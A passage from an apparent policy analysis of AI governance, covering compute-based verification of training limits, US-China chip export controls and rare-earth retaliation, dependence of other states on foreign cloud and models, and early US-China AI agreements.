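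Some of the most capable models may never be released to the public. Checks on declared models would miss a model that outsiders don't know exists, because they can't sample its answers. Compute accounting could still reveal its training, provided it covered research chips as well as those serving customers. For models that are known but unreleased, Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep them from leaving a data centre and close monitoring of everything that runs there.

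### Why frontier projects may stay visible

Building the most advanced systems still takes very large sites. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has more than 50 times the computing power that Parshall's 20,000-chip run needs. Even that smaller run would require a building of several thousand square metres and as much electricity as 26,000 homes. Parshall counts only about fifty US industrial sites that draw enough power to conceal such a run, all in heavily documented industries such as oil refining and steel.

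A secret project can't make up for a small site by running for many years, because if a run lasts long enough, a competitor that starts later with better methods and chips will finish first. Parshall estimates that the longest run worth starting is about two years under a strict agreement, and it would be shorter at today's pace of progress. If the parties also track new chips from the factory, a cheat can't easily expand or replace its hidden stock. Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip production to stay concentrated enough for such tracking in the coming years.

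These arguments are convincing for a limit on systems well beyond today's frontier, which would probably need more chips than a state could easily hide. They are much weaker for systems that are already possible, because the number of chips needed to reproduce them will keep falling. How long a limit stays enforceable depends heavily on whether efficiency improves threefold or 1.5-fold a year. To hold improvement to the lower rate, an agreement would have to restrain research into better training methods, and much of that research needs far fewer chips than the training runs it improves.

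## The United States and China: chips and rare earths used as pressure

The dispute between the United States and China over chips and rare earths tests whether mutual dependence restrains rivals when each can see most of what the other does. A state can't easily hide a halt in exports, as it can a training run for months, because customs offices publish trade figures every month and buyers complain at once.

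### Chip controls and a limited reply

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia then designed slower versions that were just within the limits. The department banned those too in October 2023, and in December 2024 it restricted the fast memory that AI chips need.

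China was far more vulnerable than the United States, since it had no comparable chips and couldn't make them in quantity. But a chip ban hurts slowly, because the chips China had already bought kept working. No assembly line stopped, and Chinese leaders faced no crisis that a concession would have ended. Nor was Washington asking for a concession. Fishman calls the controls a strategy of attrition, meant to contain Chinese technology rather than change Chinese behaviour. Since no change of policy would have restored China's access to the chips, its best response was to develop its own.

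China's early retaliation was mild. In August 2023, China began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium. In December 2024, a day after the United States announced its rules on memory chips, China banned exports of both metals and of antimony to the United States. American buyers still got some antimony through Thailand and Mexico, because other countries could still buy it from China and resell it.

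### Magnets and stopped factories

In April 2025 President Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world, and the rate on Chinese goods soon reached 145%. On 4 April China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. The rule covered buyers in every country, which made it much harder to evade than the ban on antimony.

| Month | Magnets exported from China to the United States |
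|---|---|
| May 2025 | 46 tonnes |
| June 2025 | 353 tonnes |
| August 2025 | about 590 tonnes |
| July 2026 | about 640 tonnes |
| August 2026 | 512 tonnes |

These figures are Chinese customs data. MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026), which relays *Financial Times* reporting, gives the figures for May 2025 and August 2026. Those for August 2025 and July 2026 are calculated from the percentages in the same article.

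Carmakers keep small stocks of magnets and can't redesign a motor in a few weeks. Ford stopped making its Explorer in Chicago for a week in May 2025, and Suzuki halted production of the Swift in Japan. The United States was now the more vulnerable side and looked for something that would hurt China just as quickly. In late May it stopped exports of chip-design software, jet engine parts, and ethane, a gas used to make plastics.

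Negotiators agreed on a framework in London on 10 June, 67 days after China introduced the licences. China promised to approve more of them, and the United States promised to lift the measures it had just imposed. China gained more from the deal because it kept the licensing system and limited many licences to six months, so it could repeat the threat at each renewal.

The United States also made a concession on chips. In April it had blocked sales of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China. In July it agreed to let sales resume, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the trade deal over magnets. But Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the chips and discouraged Chinese companies from buying them. Beijing may have feared another cut-off more than it wanted the extra computing power, or it may have wanted to keep customers for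 Huawei.

### The October threat and the truce

On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its blacklists. China replied on 9 October with much broader controls, which covered five more rare earths. According to the newsletter Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), the controls also applied for the first time to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. US chip rules had long covered foreign-made goods in the same way. Trump then threatened an additional 100% tariff.

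Trump and Xi Jinping settled this dispute in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, 21 days after the Chinese announcement and before most of the new controls took effect. China suspended the controls for a year, along with its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Washington suspended the ownership rule for a year and cut one of its tariffs from 20% to 10%.

China therefore won concessions faster the second time, and without stopping any more factories. The chokepoint was still effective in October, and China's use of it in April had probably made the new threat easier to believe. But rare earths may not fully explain the concessions. The tariffs were hurting both economies, and the two governments had already agreed to cut them in Geneva in May, before the magnet shortage was at its worst.

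The truce also left in place China's older restrictions, imposed in April 2025, on seven rare earth elements. Exporters still need a licence for each sale. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets work at high temperatures.

In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the measure American export rules use. Fishman describes two camps in the administration. One, which includes Secretary of State Marco Rubio, wants to deny China chips to slow its progress in AI. The other wants to sell them so that China becomes "addicted", in Lutnick's word.

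Both policies are coherent, but alternating between them weakens each. Chinese developers benefit from the chips they get between bans, and the bans give them a reason not to rely on future deliveries. Fishman also argues that tightening restrictions gradually is rarely wise, because the target starts adapting after the first step. American chip controls have followed this pattern since 2022.

### A year of meetings and short supplies

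Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the first two meetings produced a Board of Trade, a similar body for investment and a promise to communicate better about AI risks. After the September meeting, the governments also proposed cutting tariffs on $60 billion of goods, but they had not finalised the plan by November, according to *China extends US trade truce by 2 months*, a Reuters report published by AsiaOne (2026).

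Fulco reports in *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit* that the September meeting made no progress on minerals. Washington already believed that China had not fully kept its Busan promise of uninterrupted supply. Magnet shipments to the United States in August were 13% lower than a year earlier and 20% lower than in July. The consultancy Capital Economics thought China was testing the limits of the truce by approving licences slowly.

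The August figure doesn't prove this, because exports to Germany fell by 22% over the same year, more than those to the United States. China may have been slow with licences for everyone, or demand may have been weak. Exports of another rare earth, yttrium, to the United States rose in July, as Smith reports in *China exports to US rise of rare earth critical to aerospace sector* (2026). Yttrium protects jet engines from heat.

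Hsiao (2026), in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, finds that in the first half of the year China exported more magnets than ever, and that they flowed freely to most countries but not to the United States or Japan. This is stronger evidence of political control, because a general shortage can't explain the difference between countries.

Even in trade, compliance is only partly visible. US officials can see within weeks that shipments have dropped, but not whether a Chinese official is deliberately withholding a licence. China can therefore apply mild pressure without openly breaking the truce, and the United States has to decide whether a shortfall of this size is worth a new confrontation.

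Prices give some idea of the pressure. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reports in *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (2026) that China's rare-earth exports fell by 8.7% by weight over the first ten months of 2026. In October their value rose by 45% from a year earlier to $82 million, according to Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026). If October's weight fell by the same 8.7%, the average price rose by almost 60%, though some of that could reflect a shift towards more expensive elements.

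The same customs data show how little China risks by withholding rare earths. It exported $39.6 billion of chips of all kinds in October, about 480 times as much. (The $82 million doesn't include finished magnets.)

On 9 November, a day before the truce was due to end, China extended it, but only until 10 January 2027. According to AsiaOne's report, China agreed to continue suspending an extra 24% tariff, port fees on American-linked ships, and measures against 27 American companies. A second Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), adds the October 2025 rare-earth controls to that list. China warned that it would respond if Washington replaced the tariffs that American courts had struck down. The court rulings took away one of the United States' means of pressure and left it more reliant on chips.

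Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in September that two more months would give the sides time to see what they could do on the economy. The short extension may reflect a negotiating timetable rather than a loss of confidence. Either way, a company can't base a decision about building a factory on a promise that lasts two months.

### New curbs while the truce still held

A week after the extension, the United States tightened its controls again. Chinese companies were legally renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, with computing power estimated to equal that of a million H100s. The Commerce Department sought to stop this with a rule that took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

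Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million points on the department's scale of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. To stay below it, Chinese companies would have to spread a million H100s over more than 1,300 separate sites, and the rule counts linked data centres as one. Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

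The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The US government considers these countries likely routes for diverting chips to China.

China is highly vulnerable to this rule if the United States can enforce it. Replacing the million rented chips would take about twelve sites the size of Huawei's Horinger campus. But the effect would be gradual, because the rule depends partly on what exporters know about their customers, and chips already abroad keep running while their operators apply for licences.

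The events before the rule are some of the best evidence that dependence restrains Washington. American officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to it. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and that Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June 2025. Trump was guessing at Lutnick's motive, but his guess shows that he thought avoiding a conflict with China was a plausible reason for delay.

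That caution did not last. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and ordered the rule. The Treasury also leads the trade talks with China, so the officials who best understood the risk to the truce chose to take it. They may have judged that China would not give up the truce over the rule, or that they should gain leverage before the midwinter deadline.

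A president's promise also doesn't bind Congress. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". But lawmakers were already pressing for laws that would let Congress review chip sales to China, make the Commerce Department track exported chips, and push the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking tools. The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) reports that critics of China used the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 12 November to promote three such bills. Huang had been perhaps the strongest advocate in Washington for selling AI hardware to China.

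On 16 October, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers installing restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or app, and that it exempts technology that is already public. Until China adopts a final list, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

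The draft is a weak threat to the United States because American companies have better models, and the Chinese models they use are mostly open-weight, so anyone can already download them. The draft makes more sense as an attempt to keep Chinese technology from leaving the country. It would also give Beijing a legal tool it could use if Chinese AI later became hard to replace.

### How far each side has reduced its dependence

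China now has working substitutes for American chips, though not nearly enough of them. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reports in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Answering users' questions is less demanding than training a new model, but in October 2022 few people would have expected a leading Chinese laboratory to rely on Chinese chips to serve its customers within about four years.

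China's problem is making enough chips. Huawei's chip output still provides only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia's does, and China is years from making the best lithography machines. American restrictions on memory and chipmaking tools would therefore hurt China for years, even if it no longer needed Nvidia's designs.

The United States has also begun, slowly, to replace Chinese rare earths. *US faces new pressure to build weapons without China's rare earth magnets* (Tang, Funk and Ngowi, 2026), an Associated Press article from August 2026, reports on a visit to Phoenix Tailings, a company that extracts rare earths from mining waste. The company plans to build a factory with a $500 million Pentagon loan, which will take 14 to 18 months. If work began when the article appeared, the factory would be ready between October 2027 and February 2028. Most new American mines are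 further off.

MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, plans to open a large magnet factory in 2028 and raise its capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year. At the August 2026 rate, China would ship about 6,100 tonnes of magnets a year to the United States. If the factory opens on time and gets enough dysprosium and terbium, it could replace those direct imports, though not the magnets inside imported motors and electronics. Bessent has suggested that the United States can end China's leverage within two years. The IEA expects China to still dominate refining in 2035, so the world as a whole may depend on China for much longer.

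The United States may end its dependence on Chinese rare earths sooner for military uses, which matter most to the government, than for cars. Weapons need far fewer magnets, so a few factories could supply enough for missiles and fighter jets, and Washington is tightening its rules against Chinese minerals in military equipment. The United States would then have less reason to back down in a dispute, although another cut-off could still close car plants.

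Japan has been slow to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths. After China restricted supplies in 2010, Japan cut the Chinese share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60% in a little over a decade. In January 2026 China put pressure on Japan again, over Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan. In August shipments to Japan were down from a year earlier by 17% for magnets, 48% for rare-earth compounds and 95% for unwrought tungsten, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). Drezner is right that China's leverage weakened after 2010, but China still had enough to use again in 2026. It is less clear that this was enough to win a concession, because China would have had little reason to keep the limits in place if Japan had given it what it wanted.

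A truce can slow the search for substitutes. The Northern Miner's *China truce could stall Canada’s rare earths* (2026), an opinion piece, warns that a longer truce could make Canadian projects harder to finance. Investors back an expensive mine when they fear a shortage, but if Chinese supplies return, the mine must compete with cheaper material. China could therefore raise fears of a shortage, get a concession from its customers, and then sell freely enough to discourage their new suppliers.

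Governments can prevent this by guaranteeing prices. In July 2025 the Pentagon promised MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for its main product for ten years, nearly twice the market price at the time. The guarantee lets MP Materials keep building even if China floods the market, but taxpayers bear the cost.

### Whether dependence restrains or wears out

Both confrontations in 2025 ended in a deal once each side had threatened to withhold something the other could not quickly replace. Neither government has since reimposed a full cut-off on the other, and each has extended or tolerated arrangements it dislikes. On this reading, dependence makes an open break too damaging, though it doesn't make the rivals friendly or stop them from testing each other.

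The other reading is that each use of a chokepoint pushes the target to develop substitutes sooner, so the restraint lasts only until they arrive. The chip controls gave Huawei a protected market, and the magnet shortage brought Pentagon money to companies that had struggled to find investors. Gold (2026), in *Rare Earth Production in the US Shows Signs of Life*, thinks China may have overplayed its hand. Fishman points out that even a partial substitute can be useful. After seeing American sanctions on Russia in 2014, China built a payments network that it could expand in a crisis, without intending to replace the dollar. A partial substitute for chips or magnets could likewise let a country survive a cut-off long before it could do without foreign supplies.

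Both readings fit what has happened so far, because they concern different lengths of time. Factories run short of magnets in weeks, while mines and chip plants take years to build, so neither side could have ended its dependence on the other in time to affect the bargaining in 2025. Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The Business Times, thinks the Chinese want to prolong "this fragile stability for as long as they can". They would want that whether they valued the trade or wanted time to build chips before the next confrontation.

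Evidence from the next few years could separate the two readings.

| What to watch | If dependence keeps restraining both sides | If each use wears the restraint out |
|---|---|---|
| Another halt in magnet exports after 2028 | Brings American concessions within weeks, as in 2025 | Brings smaller concessions or none |
| Rare-earth projects while Chinese supplies are plentiful | Lose customers and funding | Continue, with government support |
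| Chinese demand when Washington allows better chips | Rises, at Huawei's expense | Stays low, because Beijing discourages purchases |
| New restrictions as substitutes appear | Remain few and easy to reverse | Become more frequent and harder to reverse |

The evidence for the third row already leans towards the pressure wearing out, since Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025. But the H20 was a weak chip, so China lost relatively little by refusing it. Chinese companies' response to a steady offer of much better chips would be more informative.

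The remote-access rule in the fourth row is harder to judge. It came while China's substitutes were still scarce and before the main American magnet plants opened, so growing independence doesn't explain it well. American officials may have expected the rule to be too mild to provoke Chinese retaliation.

The 10 January deadline will give an early indication. If China brings back its October 2025 controls in response to the rule, and Washington then delays or softens the rule before 17 February, China will have used rare earths to force another American retreat. If both governments keep their new restrictions but still extend the truce, dependence will have protected the trade in magnets without slowing the contest over AI. If the truce collapses while American factories still need Chinese magnets and Chinese laboratories still need American chips, strong mutual dependence will have failed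 to restrain the two powers.

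## States that rely on foreign AI infrastructure

China could answer American chip controls by withholding magnets. Most other states that rely on AI have nothing comparable to withhold. They rent computing power, buy chips under licence and use models that run in another country, so a break in relations would usually hurt them far more than it would hurt their supplier.

### What a supplier can switch off

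Amazon held 26% of the world cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% and Oracle 4%, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Four smaller American companies (SpaceX, Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce) together held another 9%. Alibaba, the largest Chinese provider, held 4%.

European cloud providers' share of the European market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has barely changed since, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Their revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now hold about 70% of it.

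Nvidia supplies most AI chips, and no company in Europe, the Gulf or India competes with it on any scale. The strongest models are American, and customers mostly use them over the internet. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese.

These kinds of dependence differ in how quickly a cut-off hurts.

| What the state gets from abroad | Effect of a cut-off |
|---|---|
| Models that run in a foreign data centre | Use stops at once |
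| Rented cloud services | Services stop at once, and customers may lose access to their data |
| Chips in the state's own data centres | Chips keep working, but the state can't replace them or add more |
| Downloaded open-weight models | Models keep working, but improvements stop |

A state that runs a Chinese open-weight model on chips it already owns is harder to coerce than one that rents a better American model, at least until the model or the chips go out of date.

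### Access cut off or made conditional

The most sweeping cut-off so far came in June 2026. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). Anthropic then withdrew both models (The Business Times, *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos*, 2026), so American customers lost access too.

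ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was among those that lost access. Some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept a preview version (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). Two weeks after the order, the US government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to The Business Times (2026, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*). By November, Anthropic described a successor, Fable 5.2, as generally available, but organisations had to apply for Mythos 5.2.

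An agency that defends European networks lost access to a tool overnight because of a problem it had no part in, and American users regained access first. This happened even though the US government was not using the order to win a concession from Europe.

Sanctions can have the same effect. In February 2025 President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. AP reported that May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account, though Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. In July the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, and Microsoft then suspended services to the company. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. The Nayara case shows that European sanctions can reach a company in a third country through an American supplier.

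Washington has also attached political conditions to technology. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati AI company, after G42 sold its holdings in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Huawei equipment. American officials helped arrange the deal. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped AI chip sales to most of the world, including NATO members such as Poland. The Trump administration dropped it in May. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) explains that the new administration wants American models and hardware to spread widely, partly because it believes this will preserve American leverage.

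### Strikes on data centres and damage to cables

On 1 March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, objects hit an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. About 60 Amazon services went down in the region, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. Amazon later confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the UAE and that a strike near a third site, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

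*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the outages affected banking and payments. Amazon warned that recovery would be slow and urged customers to move their work to other regions. Drone activity disrupted its Bahrain operations again later that month. The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* cites a Reuters report that the UAE strike was the first time military action was known to have disrupted a major American technology company's data centre.

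These attacks show that a state hosting a foreign company's data centres can suffer because of wars fought by the company's home government. The attacks are weak evidence of whether rivals would sabotage a bid for superintelligence, because they hit ordinary cloud services in a war that had already begun.

Ships often damage undersea cables, and intent is usually hard to prove. In early 2024 the *Rubymar*, a cargo ship that Houthi forces had hit with a missile, probably cut three Red Sea cables with its anchor as it drifted. The telecoms company HGC estimated that the damage affected a quarter of traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East, but carriers rerouted much of it. In June 2025 a Taiwanese court sentenced a Chinese captain to three years in prison for deliberately cutting a cable to the Penghu islands. The operator moved that cable's traffic to other cables. Customers of a wrecked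 data centre can switch automatically to another only if they have already copied their data and software there.

### Joining a bloc, building at home or hedging

In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of states that cooperate on AI supply chains. It grew from seven signatories to 25 by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, which the Government of Lithuania has published, members make a non-binding promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology.

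The Netherlands and the European Commission signed on 23 June, while Anthropic's newest models were still closed to foreigners. Singapore went further in mid-November, when it joined the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, the UAE and Britain in signing the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop unauthorised transfers of sensitive AI technology, as Combs (2026) reports in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. Days later, the new American rule on remote access took effect and required licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore. Membership may help a state negotiate, but it doesn't guarantee supply.

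Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, warned in a speech published in the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* that opponents use dependency "as a leash". He also said that American-led systems must become the global default. A state that follows his advice will depend less on China and more on the United States.

Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that Pax Silica has produced few results so far. The San Francisco signatories agreed on five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) raises doubts about who will finance and monitor the group's plans, including a proposed $250 million fund.

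Chatham House, a British policy institute, argued in 2026 that middle powers have become less willing to pursue strict rules because they worry about access to frontier technology. Many developing countries depend on the United States or China for AI, so they put access ahead of regulation. The EU has also shifted towards competitiveness, partly because it fears an American backlash. Dependence adds to the usual incentive to free-ride, because a middle power that adopts strict rules may lose investment or access, while the rest of the world shares any gain in safety.

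In June 2026, 35 states signed a second Pax Silica text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which commits them to "a pro-growth regulatory environment". That fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because many of these governments may have preferred light rules anyway. Chatham House itself notes that France and Germany lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act because they feared for their companies' competitiveness.

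The EU is also trying to build its own capacity. On 3 June the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to triple European data-centre capacity within five to seven years, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). Providers could use a four-level scale to show public-sector buyers how independent they are of foreign control, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. The Commission wants European providers to double their market share to 30% by 2035, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. To reach that target, they would have to increase their sales sixfold if the market triples by then.

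Public spending on European cloud services is still small. Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) reports that in April the Commission awarded four contracts worth up to €180 million over six years. That is at most €30 million a year, or 0.05% of the 2024 market. Private demand is growing faster. The German provider T-Systems says demand for its European-controlled cloud has more than quadrupled since mid-2025. But these providers still need foreign chips.

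The Netherlands is hedging. In May 2026, a month before it joined Pax Silica, it blocked an American takeover of Solvinity, the company that runs the Dutch login system for public services. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch government feared US law could give Washington access to data held in the Netherlands. Hedging between American and Chinese suppliers is harder when one side demands exclusivity, as Washington did with G42.

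### Who bore the cost of the chip controls

The United States needed Dutch and Japanese help to keep chipmaking tools out of China, because Chinese factories could otherwise replace some American machines with Dutch or Japanese ones. All the allies would share the security benefit, but each would lose its own sales, so each had a reason to free-ride.

The Netherlands had kept ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019. But after the United States restricted a much wider range of tools in October 2022, Japan took nine months to introduce its own new controls and the Netherlands took eleven. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, earned more than 40% of its revenue in China in the year to March 2024.

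These sales suggest that restraint cost the allies less at first than one would expect from the size of the Chinese market. They don't prove that either government delayed to win orders, because much of the equipment consisted of older types that the controls allowed, Chinese factories were stockpiling, and American toolmakers benefited from the same boom.

The allies also had to fear Chinese retaliation. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation if it tightened its controls further, and that Toyota worried about its supply of minerals. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, China blocked exports of the company's chips, and carmakers around the world faced shortages within weeks.

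Washington mainly used pressure to get its allies to adopt controls like its own. In 2024 it threatened to apply US law to foreign tools that contained American technology. That December it issued such a rule but exempted Japan and the Netherlands because they had comparable controls.

Suppose stopping sales of its machines costs an ally 20 and brings it security worth 5. Washington could pay it more than 15 to stop. If Washington can instead block the sales under US law, the ally will lose the 20 whatever it does, so it may as well cooperate and keep some control over licensing. This is cheaper for Washington than paying, but it gives the ally a reason to redesign its machines without American parts.

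The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would let the US government stop ASML from selling and servicing less advanced machines in China. Gore-Langton reports that this business accounts for about a fifth of ASML's expected revenue in 2026. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, travelled to Washington in June mainly to argue against the bill, and signed the Pax Silica declaration on the same trip. His government hoped to persuade Congress that existing restrictions were enough. The House has since added the bill to its annual defence legislation, according to AIAIAI.FYI, so signing the declaration seems to have had little effect on Congress.

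American pressure limited free-riding among the allies because their companies depended on American technology and their governments on American protection. China has been building its own tools to escape that kind of pressure, so an agreement with China would need a different means of enforcement.

### How dependent states could help an agreement

If verification relies on counting chips, it needs the cooperation of the states where they are made. Companies in Taiwan and South Korea could register processors and memory as they leave the factory and give Washington and Beijing the same records. Beijing claims Taiwan and would not accept its government as a treaty partner, but it might accept records from TSMC if outside inspectors could check them.

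The Netherlands could also help because ASML's engineers service machines inside Chinese chip factories. The engineers know where the machines are and probably have some idea of how heavily the factories use them. If the MATCH Act ended that servicing, it would end a possible source of information about China's chip output.

Some tools for tracking goods already exist or are in development. The United States plans a $50 million project in Panama to verify AI-related cargo. Bean thinks the project's real-time data could help enforce export controls on chips and minerals. China would have no reason to trust an American system, but a similar one under joint control could count chips for both countries.

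A third state could also host the trusted data centre that inspectors would need in order to re-run declared work. The host would have to protect both sides' secrets, resist pressure from both, and keep the building safe in a war. The Gulf states have money, electricity and ties to both powers, but the March strikes make them less attractive hosts.

Finally, third states could mediate or develop shared methods for testing AI. Werbach notes that Britain and Singapore have made such assessments central to their AI policies. But both signed the San Francisco Declaration. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, dismissed it as an "exclusive small circle". A state that joins one power's bloc to secure its supplies becomes less acceptable to the other power as a neutral party. Brazil and Indonesia did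 not sign and would be easier for Beijing to accept. However, the November rule brought advanced chips bound for both countries under American licensing, which gives Washington leverage over them too.

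## Attempts to agree on AI: what was promised and what was done

Governments and AI companies have already made promises about AI, and what they have done since gives some evidence of whether rivals will hold back. A promise is a test of restraint only if keeping it means giving something up and others could notice if it were broken. Few of the promises so far meet both conditions.

### A human decision to launch

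In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments published the agreement in their separate accounts of the meeting and did not sign it, though Werbach calls it a signed agreement. They arranged no inspections and set no penalty for breaking it.

Inspections might not have helped much. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for passing on a launch order if an attack destroyed the leadership, and the Western public learned of it only in the 1990s. Even an inspector who found an officer at the controls couldn't tell whether that officer would overrule the software.

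Neither government is known to have broken the promise, but both would probably have behaved the same way without it. The United States had already adopted the same policy in 2022, and few leaders would want software that could start a nuclear war without their approval.

### The incident channel

American and Chinese officials also discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. Two years later, at the Beijing summit, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. He also said China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the governments had signed nothing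 by mid-September.

On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents, and left chip controls out of it (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Within a week the two governments had agreed to create a channel for such incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press story.

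Leaving out chips probably made agreement easier, since neither side had to give up any leverage. The dialogue is still connected to the trade dispute, however. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' trade consultations, led the first round as part of them. Officials who can trade concessions across both subjects may find deals that AI specialists could not. They could also suspend the AI talks over an unrelated dispute, as China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

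The US and Chinese governments described their agreement differently. The White House called the forum a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and said the leaders had agreed on that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's statements kept the term "artificial intelligence". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary didn't mention testing.

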